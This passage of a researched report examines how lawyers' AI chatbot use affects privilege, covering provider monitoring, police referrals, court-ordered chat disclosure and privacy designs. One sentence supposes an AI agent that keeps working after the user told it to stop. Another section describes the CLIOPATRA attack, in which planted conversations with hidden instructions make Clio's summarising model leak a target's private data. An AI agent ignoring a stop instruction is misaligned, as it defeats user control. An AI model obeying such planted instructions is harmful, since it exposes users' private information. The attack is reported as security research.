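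Osborne Clarke describes this as the first direct comment by an English court or tribunal on AI and privilege. The comment has several weaknesses. ChatGPT is not open source, meaning software whose code anyone may inspect, and a private chat does not appear on the public internet. The decision letters came from the government, which was the opposing party, so they were not privileged against it. The judges also did not discuss whether a client should lose privilege because a lawyer uploaded material.

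The barrister Peter Fields points out in *When You Upload, What Have You Disclosed?* that the remark was not needed to decide the case. Nobody had argued the issue or given evidence about how the technology works, so the High Court does not have to follow the remark. He suggests that lawyers ask whether the provider reserves the right to let a human see the data, including for safety review. If it does, he would keep confidential material out of the tool.

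Fields rejects the argument that an upload discloses nothing because the model converts text into numbers. He cites research in which a computer recovered names, dates and financial details from such numbers. Safety reviewers read the stored chat log, so they would not need to reconstruct anything.

Whether a human can read the text is a useful practical test, but it does not quite match English privilege law. English lawyers already give privileged papers to translators and document-review companies whose staff read them in confidence. Privilege therefore need not be lost merely because a reviewer who is equally bound to secrecy reads a flagged note. A provider could also weaken confidentiality without any human review, by reserving a right to hand stored chats to the authorities.

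Applying the test also requires an accurate reading of the product's terms. Fields writes that Copilot's enterprise terms bar human review, but the Illinois ARDC's guide cited 2025 Microsoft documentation under which moderators could read abuse logs for OpenAI models on Azure. An English firm cannot assume that every Microsoft AI product works like the one the tribunal had in mind.

Despite these criticisms, the remark has spread. According to Fields, the Bar Standards Board's 2026 guidance for barristers and the Law Society's material for solicitors both cite it. Chambers and Partners reports that "the Chancellor", presumably the head of the High Court's Chancery Division, also cited it when stressing confidentiality. An English lawyer who uploads client material to a consumer chatbot therefore risks a complaint to the regulator, even if a higher court later rejects the tribunal's reasoning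 on privilege. In May 2026 Linklaters noted that the Employment Tribunal had not yet ruled on the subject.

### Service providers and professional secrets in Germany

Section 203 of the German Criminal Code makes it a crime for doctors, psychotherapists, lawyers, tax advisers and members of several other professions to reveal a client's secret without authority. The basic penalty is a fine or up to a year in prison. For a long time, the law left professionals unsure whether they could use outside IT companies without every client's consent.

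Parliament amended the section in 2017. Professionals may now disclose secrets to outside people who contribute to their work, as far as necessary to use those people's services. The service provider's staff are now criminally liable if they reveal the secrets without authority. A professional who fails to bind an outside contributor to secrecy also commits an offence if that person then reveals a secret.

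Section 43e of the Federal Lawyers' Act turns this permission into detailed duties for lawyers. The lawyer does not need the client's consent to give a service provider necessary access, but must choose the provider carefully and stop using it if it no longer meets the requirements. The contract must be in text form, which includes e-mail, and must:

- bind the provider to secrecy and explain the criminal consequences of a breach;
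- require the provider to learn secrets only as far as it needs to perform the contract;
- specify whether the provider may use other people to perform it and, if so, require the provider to bind them to secrecy too.

A German lawyer needs the client's consent to use a service provided directly for one particular case. A subscription that a firm uses for all its work probably does not require consent, but an AI system set up to analyse the evidence in the poisoning trial might. If the provider works abroad, secrets must be protected there to a standard comparable to Germany's, unless the particular information does not require it. The lawyer would therefore need to know where an American provider's reviewers and servers are located.

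A provider's reviewers can sign promises of secrecy, and the provider can impose the same duty on outside contractors. The necessity requirement is harder to meet. An engineer who opens a file to repair a failed upload needs to see it to perform the contract, but a reviewer opens the poisoning note to find out whether the user is breaking the provider's rules. OpenAI offers a service without routine human review, which undermines the argument a provider could make that no responsible company can run a powerful model without such checks. It would undermine the same argument under the protective order in *Morgan*.

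Police referrals create a further conflict, because a reviewer bound to secrecy who sends the note to the police without authority could commit the offence in section 203. German law requires anyone who learns of a planned murder to report it if it can still be prevented, so secrecy would not stop a reviewer from warning about a future poisoning. That duty does not cover the note, which describes a death that has already happened. A provider that reserves a general right to report past crimes would have trouble accepting the German contract terms without an exception for professional users.

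If the provider accepts them, the client gets protection that American privilege law does not clearly offer. The German Code of Criminal Procedure lets people who assist a lawyer's work under a contract refuse to testify, and the lawyer normally decides whether they use that right. Prosecutors therefore cannot necessarily make the provider testify about what the lawyer uploaded. This protection applies in German proceedings, but an American court would not have to follow it when ordering an American company to produce a chat.

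### European bar guidance

The Council of Bars and Law Societies of Europe (CCBE) represents the national bars of European countries. Under its code of conduct, which governs lawyers' cross-border work, lawyers must require their staff and anyone else they engage in providing their services to observe the same duty of confidentiality as they do. The CCBE's 2025 guide to generative AI warns lawyers against entering client information into tools without adequate safeguards.

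"The same duty" would be a demanding standard for a provider's reviewers if the CCBE's rule applied to them. A lawyer ordinarily may not tell the police that a client has described a past crime. A reviewer who may do so has a weaker duty, even under a confidentiality agreement with the AI company. The CCBE probably wrote the rule for people who help with legal work, such as translators and experts. A lawyer who wants to follow it with an AI provider could ask for a contract that either keeps staff from reading the text or forbids them to report it unless the law requires it.

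## Disclosure of monitored conversations to police, courts and buyers

A provider may report a stored conversation to the police without being asked, a court may order the provider to hand it over, or a buyer may acquire it along with the rest of a failed business. The client makes none of these decisions and may never learn of them.

### Tumbler Ridge and the Florida arrest

In June 2025, OpenAI suspended an account over conversations about gun violence. On February 10, 2026, the account's owner, then 18, attacked a secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. The Government of British Columbia (2026) counts eight people killed, including an educator and five children aged 11 to 13, and 27 wounded.

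OpenAI's staff had read the conversations before suspending the account, but they did not call the police because they found no credible and imminent plan. In a letter to Canada's AI minister that February, OpenAI said it had since made its criteria more flexible, because someone planning violence may not mention the target, method or timing. Under the new criteria, it would refer the same account to the police.

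The minister then asked OpenAI to reconsider whether to refer each message it had flagged in the past year to Canada's national police (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). This request shows why long storage of flagged text matters to lawyers. A reviewer may clear a defence lawyer's question about poison today, but if the company still has the text next year, another reviewer can judge it by looser criteria for referral.

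In the Florida case, a 30-year-old woman wrote to Claude on September 26, 2026, that she was going to shoot up the sheriff's office, and the next night she wrote that she had a new gun. According to the arrest report, as recounted in *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’* (Dellinger, 2026), Anthropic's automated monitoring flagged the messages, staff read them, and the company alerted law enforcement. Officers arrested her at home and charged her with making written threats, a felony with a maximum sentence of 15 years. She told them she used Claude like a diary. Anthropic had not confirmed this account when Tech Times UK published *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026).

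Florida's law on written threats covers a threat sent "in any manner in which it may be viewed by another person" (quoted in McArthur, 2022, *Felony or free speech*). A diary in a locked drawer would not meet that condition, and a chat that only software could read might not either. The prosecution may therefore have to argue that Anthropic's staff could read the messages. If that argument succeeds, the safety monitoring that revealed the threat will also be part of what made it a crime.

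Some referrals lead police to a person in danger. TechSpot reports that OpenAI contacted the FBI about a ChatGPT user in Palm Beach County, Florida, who had repeatedly described plans to harm an ex-girlfriend. According to a police affidavit, local officers identified the woman and found that the user had been sending her anonymous messages.

Companies now have more reason to report than to stay silent. British Columbia has hired law firms in Vancouver and California to explore legal action against OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge. A mistaken report mainly harms the user, who may face armed police or lose the secrecy of a legal consultation.

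### What six companies disclose about referrals

Cheon and colleagues asked when a company can justify a proactive referral and how much companies tell the public about their criteria. In October 2026 they collected 27 public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI. They derived eight criteria, partly from US laws that let doctors, therapists and communications companies break confidentiality to prevent harm:

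1. The conversation reveals a risk of serious harm to life or physical safety.
2. The harm is imminent.
3. The person, place or group at risk is identifiable.
4. A human decides on the basis of facts in the conversation, and the company has published which facts count.
5. The report goes to a suitable recipient, so risks of self-harm do not go to the police.
6. The company sends only the information needed to prevent the harm.
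7. The state separately controls any use of the conversation to punish its author.
8. Users know the criteria and procedure in advance, and learn of the referral once the danger has passed.

Some criteria carry more weight than others. For instance, a company could refer a conversation even without an imminent date or a known target if the user had bought a gun for an attack and a human reviewer had confirmed a realistic danger. The researchers did not grade companies on the seventh criterion because it applies to governments.

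| Company | Published grounds for disclosure | Police or government named as recipient | Human decision promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety notice: imminent and credible risk to others. Privacy policy: also rights, property and breaches of law or terms | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Serious harm to any person or to property | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Emergencies, and crimes against the company, its staff or its customers | Yes | No |
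| Meta | Seven situations, including emergencies, fraud and suspicious activity | Yes | No |
| Google | Harm to rights, property or safety | No | No |
| xAI | Protection of rights, property and personal safety | No | No |

None of the six companies disclosed the specific facts that trigger a referral, required an identifiable target, or promised to tell users after a referral. Five promise, with exceptions, to notify users when a government requests their data. A defence lawyer might therefore hear about a subpoena for the poisoning note but not about a report the provider made on its own initiative.

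OpenAI looks much more restrained than the others only if its safety notice overrides its privacy policy, and the company does not say which prevails. The researchers gave priority to the narrower notice. Their main findings do not depend on that choice, because none of the documents they analysed contains the missing facts, target requirement or notice. The researchers also graded the companies, using their own guidelines, and all three graders agreed on 41 of 48 judgments. The study cannot show how often companies refer users or whether their unpublished rules are stricter.

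### The emergency exception in the Stored Communications Act

The Stored Communications Act, a federal law from 1986, generally bars companies that carry or store the public's communications from disclosing the contents. One exception, section 2702(b)(8), lets a provider disclose contents to the government if it believes in good faith that an emergency "involving danger of death or serious physical injury" requires disclosure without delay. The provider may disclose only communications that relate to the emergency, and the exception does not require it to disclose them.

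A company covered by the Act would struggle to justify reporting the defence lawyer's note. The victim is already dead, so the note describes no emergency. A reviewer who mistook the questions about doses for a new plot might still believe in good faith that there was one. Another exception lets a provider give the police contents that it obtained inadvertently and that appear to concern a crime, but text that a company finds by running classifiers to look for it is hard to describe as inadvertently obtained. The provider's best argument might be the exception for consent, since the user accepted terms that allow disclosure.

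It is unclear whether the Act covers chatbots at all. Congress wrote it for two kinds of business:

- An electronic communication service lets users send or receive messages. A chatbot is an awkward fit, because the user writes to the company's own software instead of another person.
- A remote computing service stores or processes data for the public. This describes a chatbot better, but the Act protects the contents only if the provider is not authorised to access them for purposes other than storage and processing.

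Under the second definition, a provider's terms could take its chats outside the Act, because a company that is allowed to read conversations to enforce its rules, or to train on them, arguably has access for another purpose. The Milbank lawyers who analysed *Heppner* think consumer chatbots probably fall outside the Act, while Cheon and colleagues leave the question open. An API customer with zero data retention has a stronger claim to the Act's protection, but the provider usually has little to disclose.

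If the Act does not apply, it does not restrict voluntary reports to emergencies, and the company's terms become the main limit. The Act's limits on civil subpoenas would not apply either, which would make it easier for private litigants to obtain the conversations.

Police can also demand chat logs. EFF, a digital rights group, argues that the Constitution requires a warrant for them, as it does for e-mail. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) describes a newer possibility, the reverse-prompt warrant, in which police ask a provider to identify everyone who entered a particular prompt. A warrant for everyone who had asked about a rare toxin could identify the defence lawyer and the expert witness as well as the poisoner.

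### When a lawyer or therapist may speak

A provider decides for itself whether to report, within whatever limits the law and its terms impose. A lawyer with the same information must find an exception in the rules. Paragraph (b) of the ABA's Model Rule 1.6 has seven. A lawyer may reveal client information as far as the lawyer reasonably believes necessary to:

- prevent reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm;
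- prevent a crime or fraud that is reasonably certain to cause substantial financial injury, if the client is using or has used the lawyer's services to further it;
- prevent, reduce or repair such an injury after the client has used the lawyer's services in that way;
- get legal advice about complying with the professional rules;
- bring or defend a claim in a dispute with the client, or answer allegations about the lawyer's work;
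- comply with another law or a court order;
- check for conflicts of interest when lawyers change firms or firms merge.

None of these exceptions lets a lawyer volunteer a client's confession to a past killing. In 1973 Robert Garrow, accused of murder in New York, told his lawyers where he had hidden the bodies of two other victims. The lawyers found the bodies and said nothing for months, while the families did not know what had happened. Prosecutors charged one of the lawyers under health laws for failing to report a body, but a judge dismissed the charge because the lawyer owed Garrow a duty of confidentiality. If the lawyers had typed their notes into a monitored chatbot, a reviewer who read them would not have owed Garrow that duty.

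Therapists have less freedom to stay silent about future violence. In 1969 a patient at a University of California hospital told his psychologist that he planned to kill a young woman. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who briefly detained the patient and let him go, but nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, or her parents. The patient killed her. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient presents a serious danger of violence to someone must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim, which can mean warning the victim, calling the police or taking other steps.

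California later limited therapists' liability to cases in which the patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. Other states' rules differ, and some permit a warning without requiring one. Cheon and colleagues cite Lior's proposal that AI companies could owe a narrow duty modelled on *Tarasoff*. But a therapist must keep everything apart from the threat secret, while Anthropic's consumer terms place no firm limit on what the company may include in a report.

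The table compares a lawyer's position under the ABA's rule with that of a provider. The entries for the provider assume that the Stored Communications Act does not apply or that the user's acceptance of the terms counts as consent.

| What the client reveals | Lawyer | Provider |
|---|---|---|
| A completed killing | Must stay silent | May report under the broadest terms, though OpenAI's safety notice covers only imminent harm |
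| An old theft in which the lawyer played no part | Must stay silent | May report under terms that cover property or breaches of law |
| A planned fraud that does not use the lawyer's services | Must stay silent | May report under the same terms |
| Anger at a witness, with no sign of a plan | Must stay silent | May report if staff consider the words a credible threat |
| A plan to kill a named person tonight | May warn, and must in some states | May report |

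The lawyer and the provider are likely to agree only about the last case. Their disagreement about planned financial crime is important for tax and business lawyers, because clients often ask whether a scheme is legal before deciding against it.

### The crime-fraud exception

Under the crime-fraud exception, privilege does not protect a conversation in which a client seeks a lawyer's help with a present or future crime or fraud. A client who asks how to poison a relative without leaving traces therefore cannot use privilege to keep the question out of evidence, though a client who admits to a past poisoning and asks for a defence can still keep that admission out.

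Privilege does not automatically end when a lawyer gives a permitted warning. In *Purcell v. District Attorney for the Suffolk District* (1997), a man facing eviction had told a legal-aid lawyer that he intended to burn down the building. The lawyer warned the police, who found materials for starting a fire, and prosecutors wanted the lawyer to testify about the threat. The highest court in Massachusetts held that the crime-fraud exception would apply only if the man had sought the lawyer's help in committing the crime. A lawyer can therefore prevent a death without becoming a witness against the client. A provider that reports a chat cannot separate the warning from the evidence in the same way, because the report may contain the words that prosecutors want to use.

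Prosecutors could try to use a referral to invoke the exception. In *United States v. Zolin* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a judge may read disputed material privately if the evidence would lead a reasonable person to believe in good faith that the material may reveal crime or fraud. The prosecution in the poisoning case might offer the provider's report as that evidence. A classifier's score should not be enough, since many flags are mistakes, but a reviewer's written conclusion that the user was planning a murder would be harder to dismiss.

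### The order to keep deleted chats

The largest disclosures so far have come from a civil copyright case. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for training models on their articles. They wanted ChatGPT conversations as evidence, partly to look for users getting around the Times's paywall. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted".

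The order overrode users' deletions. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) explains that it covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, as well as API customers, except those with zero data retention, for whom OpenAI had nothing to preserve. It did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu. A lawyer who deleted client chats from a paid Plus account got no benefit from doing so while the order was in force.

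OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on September 26, 2025, under the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), which the parties had negotiated. OpenAI still had to keep most of the chats it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving chats from accounts linked to website domains that the publishers had identified. OpenAI said in October 2025 that only a small, audited legal and security team could access the older material, which dated from April to September 2025. Client information in chats that lawyers deleted during those months may therefore still exist.

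### The order to produce 20 million chats

The publishers also wanted to read conversations. They first asked for 1.4 billion, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, and later for 120 million. They then accepted OpenAI's offer of a sample of 20 million. In October 2025 OpenAI proposed instead to search the sample and hand over only the chats that involved the publishers' works. Wang (2025) rejected the proposal on November 7 and ordered OpenAI to hand over the whole sample after removing identifying details.

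OpenAI appealed to the district judge, arguing in its memorandum that the scale of the disclosure violated Rule 26, which requires discovery to be proportionate to the needs of the case (OpenAI, 2025). Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on January 5, 2026. National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026) sets out his reasons.

Even chats that did not reproduce an article were relevant to OpenAI's defence that its use of the articles was fair, because they could show whether ChatGPT's answers compete with the publishers' work. Stein accepted that users had sincere privacy interests but found three safeguards adequate: the sample was small compared with the tens of billions of logs OpenAI held, the company would remove identifying details, and a protective order limited what the publishers could do with the chats. National Law Review notes that he also rejected OpenAI's argument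 that Wang had to choose the least burdensome method.

OpenAI had relied on a case about secretly recorded telephone calls. Stein distinguished that case because ChatGPT users had voluntarily given OpenAI their conversations and nobody questioned OpenAI's right to keep them. That reasoning is weak for users who did not know that a stranger's lawsuit could expose their chats, but it resembles the reasoning in *Mejia*.

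The law firm Anderson Kill reports that the sample covers December 2022 to November 2024 and excludes temporary, deleted and Enterprise chats. It could still include legal work from ordinary consumer accounts. If the sample contained, say, one in every 2,000 eligible conversations, a lawyer with 500 of them would have about a 22 percent chance of having at least one included (1 − 0.9995⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.22). Removing the client's name would make identification harder, but a conversation about an unusual poisoning might still be recognisable.

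Neither the lawyer nor the client would normally know about the disclosure, so neither could object. John Recchio, by contrast, was a party to his case and persuaded a judge to quash the subpoena for his chats. The protective order reduces the practical danger, because the publishers' lawyers may use the logs only as the order allows and have no interest in a murder trial.

OpenAI says it complied with the order and restricted what the publishers can copy. It also says Anthropic had agreed to produce five million conversations in another lawsuit. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs in March 2026. In July, the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly deleting logs, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. Deleting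 chats protects users but can look like destroying evidence once a lawsuit has begun, so providers have reasons both to delete chats and to keep them.

### The sale of Character.AI's chats

If a provider fails, its users' conversations may become an asset for its creditors. Character.AI, which lets users talk to fictional companions, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. TechSpot reported in November that 42 attorneys general had objected to a sale of users' chats. In early December, the company announced that a buyer had won its platform at auction for more than $32 million, subject to court approval. The buyer will receive user data, but not the accounts or data of users under 18.

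Any AI provider's stored chats could pass to a buyer. US bankruptcy law restricts sales of personal information that would break the seller's privacy policy, though a court can approve such a sale after an independent official examines it. Users have less protection if the policy allows their information to be transferred when the business is sold. A law firm's contract with a provider would therefore need to bind any successor to the same limits on human review and disclosure.

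### Privilege after a disclosure the client did not authorise

The client holds the privilege, so an outsider ordinarily cannot waive it. If a burglar steals a lawyer's file and sends it to the police, the client can still object to its use in court. On that principle, a provider should not be able to waive the privilege by referring the poisoning note to the police.

Unlike a burglar, the provider has an agreement with the lawyer. The prosecution would argue that the lawyer had already waived the privilege by uploading the note, or that the provider's terms authorised the report. If a court accepts the first argument, the privilege was lost before the report was made. If the court accepts only the second, it still has to decide whether a lawyer who accepts those terms can give a company authority over a privilege that belongs to the client.

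Federal Rule of Evidence 502 limits waiver of attorney-client privilege and work-product protection in some of these situations. Under paragraph (b), a disclosure in a federal proceeding or to a federal office or agency is not a waiver if it meets three conditions:

- the disclosure was inadvertent;
- the holder took reasonable steps to prevent it;
- the holder promptly took reasonable steps to correct the mistake.

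The drafters mainly had in mind lawyers who hand over the wrong document. A referral fits the paragraph awkwardly because the provider sends the report on purpose, although the disclosure is accidental from the client's side. Choosing a service with zero data retention would be good evidence of reasonable steps, but using a consumer account would not. The privilege holder cannot act promptly without knowing about the report, and no company in the study by Cheon and colleagues promises to tell users. A court should measure promptness from when the lawyer learns of the referral, which may be when prosecutors disclose it before trial.

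The paragraph's protection also depends on where the provider sends its report. The FBI is a federal agency, so a report like the one in the Palm Beach case could qualify. A report sent directly to a county sheriff would not, and the client would have to rely on state law or on the general principle that an outsider cannot waive the privilege.

Rule 502(d) lets a federal court order that a disclosure connected with the litigation before it does not waive privilege, and the order binds every other federal and state court. The privilege holder need not prove that anyone took care to prevent the disclosure. A judge who orders a provider to produce millions of chats from people outside the case could use such an order to protect any privileged conversations among them. The order cannot cover a report that the provider made before any litigation was pending, or restore a privilege that the upload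 itself had already ended. Rule 502 does not mention the psychotherapist privilege, so a patient whose therapy notes appear among the chats would need a different argument.

A court may uphold privilege too late to protect the defence. Federal prosecutors often give seized legal files to a separate filter team, which removes privileged material before the trial team sees it. A local officer who receives an unexpected report about poison may not realise that a lawyer wrote the reported messages, and may follow every lead in them. Courts seldom exclude the evidence that such leads produce unless the government violated a constitutional right, such as the right to counsel. The judge might therefore keep the poisoning note from the jury after the prosecution has learned how the defence plans to challenge the dose.

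## Technical designs that limit what people can read

A provider cannot report, produce or sell a conversation that it did not keep and could not read. Several designs are meant to give users that protection while still catching misuse. They differ in where software examines the text, what it reports afterwards, and how much outsiders can check.

### Automated checks without storage

In the simplest design, a classifier checks each conversation while the model answers, and the service then discards the text. The lawyer's note about the poisoning enters the server's memory, the classifier scores it, and the service answers or refuses. OpenAI's checks under zero data retention work much like this, except that the company also receives a signal about the type of risk.

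According to OpenAI, these checks evaluate each interaction separately, so they can miss patterns that develop slowly and that a provider finds by comparing stored conversations. The same limitation applies to monitoring AI agents, which carry out long tasks for a user. If an agent keeps working after the user has told it to stop, a classifier can't detect the problem unless its input includes that instruction.

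A provider could keep a running score for each account instead of the text of its conversations. In an invented example, the classifier blocks any question that scores 0.9 or higher, and a careful attacker asks 20 questions that score 0.3 each. No single question is blocked, but the total of 6 stands out. A defence lawyer who asks 20 similar questions to test an expert's testimony also reaches 6, and without the text nobody can tell the two apart.

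Wrong flags are hard to appeal under these designs because the lawyer has to supply the conversation. Sending the client's story to the provider's staff is a deliberate disclosure, which could damage privilege more than asking the AI the original question did. The lawyer could instead describe the work in general terms, but the provider would then have less reason to believe the explanation.

Outsiders can verify little about this design. A customer can send test prompts to learn what the classifier blocks, but cannot see whether the server discards the text, so must rely on the contract and any audit the provider allows.

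### Stored text that staff cannot open

OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, which the company previewed in August 2026, is meant to find patterns that develop slowly, without giving staff the text of conversations. The customer can store the conversations on its own infrastructure, or OpenAI can store them encrypted, with only the customer holding the keys.

Automated systems then examine related interactions together. If they find a risk, the customer receives the full alert and can look up the conversation in its own records. OpenAI receives only the alert's category and severity, and can use them to decide whether to act against the account. A customer that wants to appeal can share the text.

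For the defence lawyer, this is much better than human review. OpenAI would learn that something at the law firm had triggered an alert, such as a severe one about poisons, but it could not read the client's account or give it to the police. A court that wanted the conversation would have to order the firm to produce it, and the firm could then claim privilege. The appeal problem remains, although the firm can investigate before deciding what to disclose.

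It is less clear how well the system would detect people who spread their requests over several organisations. OpenAI lists coordination across accounts among the risks it wants to detect. But if each customer's text stays in separate storage, the software may have to compare alerts instead of conversations, and alerts contain much less information.

A computer also has to decrypt the conversation before a classifier can check it. OpenAI's announcement did not describe how it would prevent its engineers from accessing that computer, but the company promised a technical white paper for September 2026. Without such documentation, a law firm can verify who stores the text and holds the keys, but has to trust OpenAI's account of what happens during the check.

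### Clio and summaries of many conversations

A provider can also study conversations in bulk and show its staff only summaries. Anthropic built a system called Clio for this purpose. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. Clio takes a sample of conversations. A model answers set questions about each one, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out private details.
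2. Another program converts these short answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and groups similar ones into clusters.
3. Clio discards any cluster that contains too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. A model writes a title and summary for each remaining cluster, again without private details.
5. A further model reads the summaries and removes any cluster that still reveals private information.

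The poisoning note might first be summarized as "the user wants help assessing toxicology evidence for a trial". An analyst would see a cluster about forensic toxicology only if enough other people had asked for similar help.

Tamkin and colleagues tested the privacy of this process on 5,000 conversations. A model scored the text at each stage from 1 (identifies an individual or a small group) to 5 (identifies nobody). About 10 percent of the original conversations scored 1 or 2, compared with about 1.5 percent of the first summaries. Almost all the final cluster summaries scored 5, and none scored below 4. The scoring model was right 98 percent of the time on a separate test set of 1,237 examples, about half of which contained invented private details.

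Clio identified the topics of 19,476 artificial conversations with 94 percent accuracy, but this fell to 84 percent on a set about harmful subjects. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, far less than paying people to read them.

These results apply to research on how people use Claude. For safety work, Anthropic switched off the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check because it wanted to find the accounts involved. Tamkin and colleagues report that a small number of authorised staff could link the results to individual accounts. If a cluster looked suspicious, designated staff could read flagged conversations. In safety work, Clio therefore limited what people read mainly by directing them to the relevant conversations.

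Clio found misuse that checks on individual conversations had missed. In one case, many accounts had asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were coordinating and removed them. Clio also helped Anthropic find clusters that its classifiers had wrongly flagged, including job applications and security-related programming questions. Both Clio and the classifiers rated a cluster of legal discussions as harmless. That is mildly reassuring for lawyers, but an average over all legal discussions is weak evidence of how questions on lethal doses are rated.

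Clio detects patterns across many conversations, so it cannot replace other monitoring. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that it is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. One person's conversations about planning a poisoning would probably not form a cluster.

### Clio's successors and an attack on them

Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights. In 2026 the company let researchers at Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluator METR design studies that each covered about 250,000 conversations. The researchers received only cluster descriptions and counts, which Anthropic's staff had checked by hand. The studies excluded business and API customers but could have included conversations from a lawyer's personal account.

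Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes an outside privacy test. The company gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to try to identify users from the clusters. The team identified nobody, but it linked one cluster to a popular piece of open-source software. Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster.

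*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes a more aggressive attack that exploits Clio's minimum cluster size. If Clio keeps only clusters of at least 50 conversations, an attacker who wants to learn about one person plants 49 that closely resemble what that person probably wrote. Clio then publishes a summary only if the target's conversation joins them. The planted conversations also contain hidden instructions for the summarising model to include the target's private information.

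The researchers attacked a local copy of Clio, using 100 artificial medical conversations mixed with about 1,000 real conversations from a public collection. The attacker knew each target's age, gender and one symptom, and tried to find out their disease. With Claude models running the system, the best version of the attack succeeded for 39 percent of targets, compared with 22 percent for guessing from the known facts alone. With Qwen models, it succeeded for 81 percent. A more cautious version guessed only when the summary contained an answer. With Claude models, it was always right but guessed for only 17 percent of targets.

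Larger samples reduced the risk but did not remove it. When the researchers mixed the targets with 100,000 real conversations and let the attacker know five symptoms, the cautious attack still worked on 2 percent of the targets with Claude models. Across the four model families tested, the final privacy check approved all 163 summaries from which the attack had extracted a disease.

Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical, because it publishes a study's dates only afterwards and the planted conversations would have to be randomly sampled from a very large volume of traffic. Annamalai and colleagues answer that outside researchers, or people they know, might learn the details in advance. Anthropic has the better argument about the danger to any particular client, since that client's conversation must also happen to be in the sample. But the experiment undermines the idea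 that combining several imperfect filters provides a guarantee.

Other companies' research systems also rely on filters and thresholds. According to Annamalai and colleagues, OpenAI removes personal details, sorts conversations into fixed categories, and publishes only results that combine at least 100 users. Microsoft and Google also remove personal details and then summarise the conversations. The researchers think similar attacks could work on all three systems but have not tried them.

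### Differential privacy

Differential privacy replaces such filters with a mathematical limit on how much one record can change the published result. A randomised procedure M satisfies it if, for any two collections of conversations D and D′ that differ in one conversation, and for any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Here Pr means probability, and e is about 2.718. Smaller values of ε (epsilon) give stronger protection. The number δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases where the main limit fails.

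Suppose a published summary would have a 1 percent chance of mentioning thallium if the lawyer's conversation were left out. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, including the conversation can raise that chance to at most about 2.7 percent, so a reader who sees the word learns little about whether the conversation was in the data. With ε = 25, the maximum multiplier rises from about 2.7 to about 72 billion, so the formula no longer sets a meaningful limit.

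Clio does not meet this definition. Tamkin and colleagues explain that formal guarantees are hard to apply to a system that writes detailed descriptions. *Urania* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents the first conversation-summary system that meets the definition. The system describes clusters with keywords that several conversations share, and adds random noise so that no single conversation has much influence on the output.

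When Annamalai and colleagues attacked a version of Urania with ε = 25, the cautious attack was right only 48 percent of the time with Claude models, compared with 100 percent against Clio. At ε = 50 it was right 65 percent of the time. The researchers chose these settings to allow a comparison, and both are much weaker than privacy researchers would normally accept. The results suggest that noise can help even when the formal guarantee is almost meaningless, but the summaries are less informative and cover fewer topics.

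Urania's guarantee also applies to each conversation separately, but a lawyer may have many about the same case. Under the standard rule for groups of records, the ε for 20 conversations is 20 times the ε for one. A system with a reasonable ε of 1 per conversation would therefore offer almost no guarantee for a case discussed in 20 conversations.

Differential privacy ensures that a result would be nearly the same without any one conversation, but an alert about a planned poisoning must depend on the conversation that reveals it. A provider can therefore use differential privacy to learn that questions about toxins are becoming more common, but not to find out who is about to use one.

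### Sealed processing and remote attestation

A trusted execution environment is a sealed area of a processor, designed so that the machine's operator cannot read its contents. The processor encrypts that area's memory with keys that never leave the chip, so an engineer who controls the rest of the server should see only scrambled data.

The user also needs evidence that the text is going to a sealed area running the promised software. Remote attestation provides it in four steps:

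1. When the sealed area starts, the chip computes a digital fingerprint of the software it has loaded.
2. The chip signs the fingerprint with a secret key, which the manufacturer vouches for.
3. The user's device checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a public list of approved software.
4. If both checks succeed, the device encrypts the prompt so that only that sealed area can read it.

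The system receives an encrypted prompt, the model computes an answer, and the system returns the answer in encrypted form. If the software stores nothing, the provider has no conversation to give to a reviewer, a court or a buyer.

Designs that limit what people can read address a problem that ordinary encryption does not solve. Axios' *OpenAI weighs encryption for temporary chats* (2025) explains that an encrypted messaging company only carries messages between other people, whereas a chatbot provider is usually one end of the conversation and receives readable text.

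Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, was the first well-known consumer AI service to use this approach. It handles requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. Apple built the servers with its own chips, removed the tools that administrators normally use to inspect a running machine, and designed the software to delete each request after answering it. Apple publishes the server software so researchers can examine it, and iPhones send requests only to servers whose fingerprints appear in a public log.

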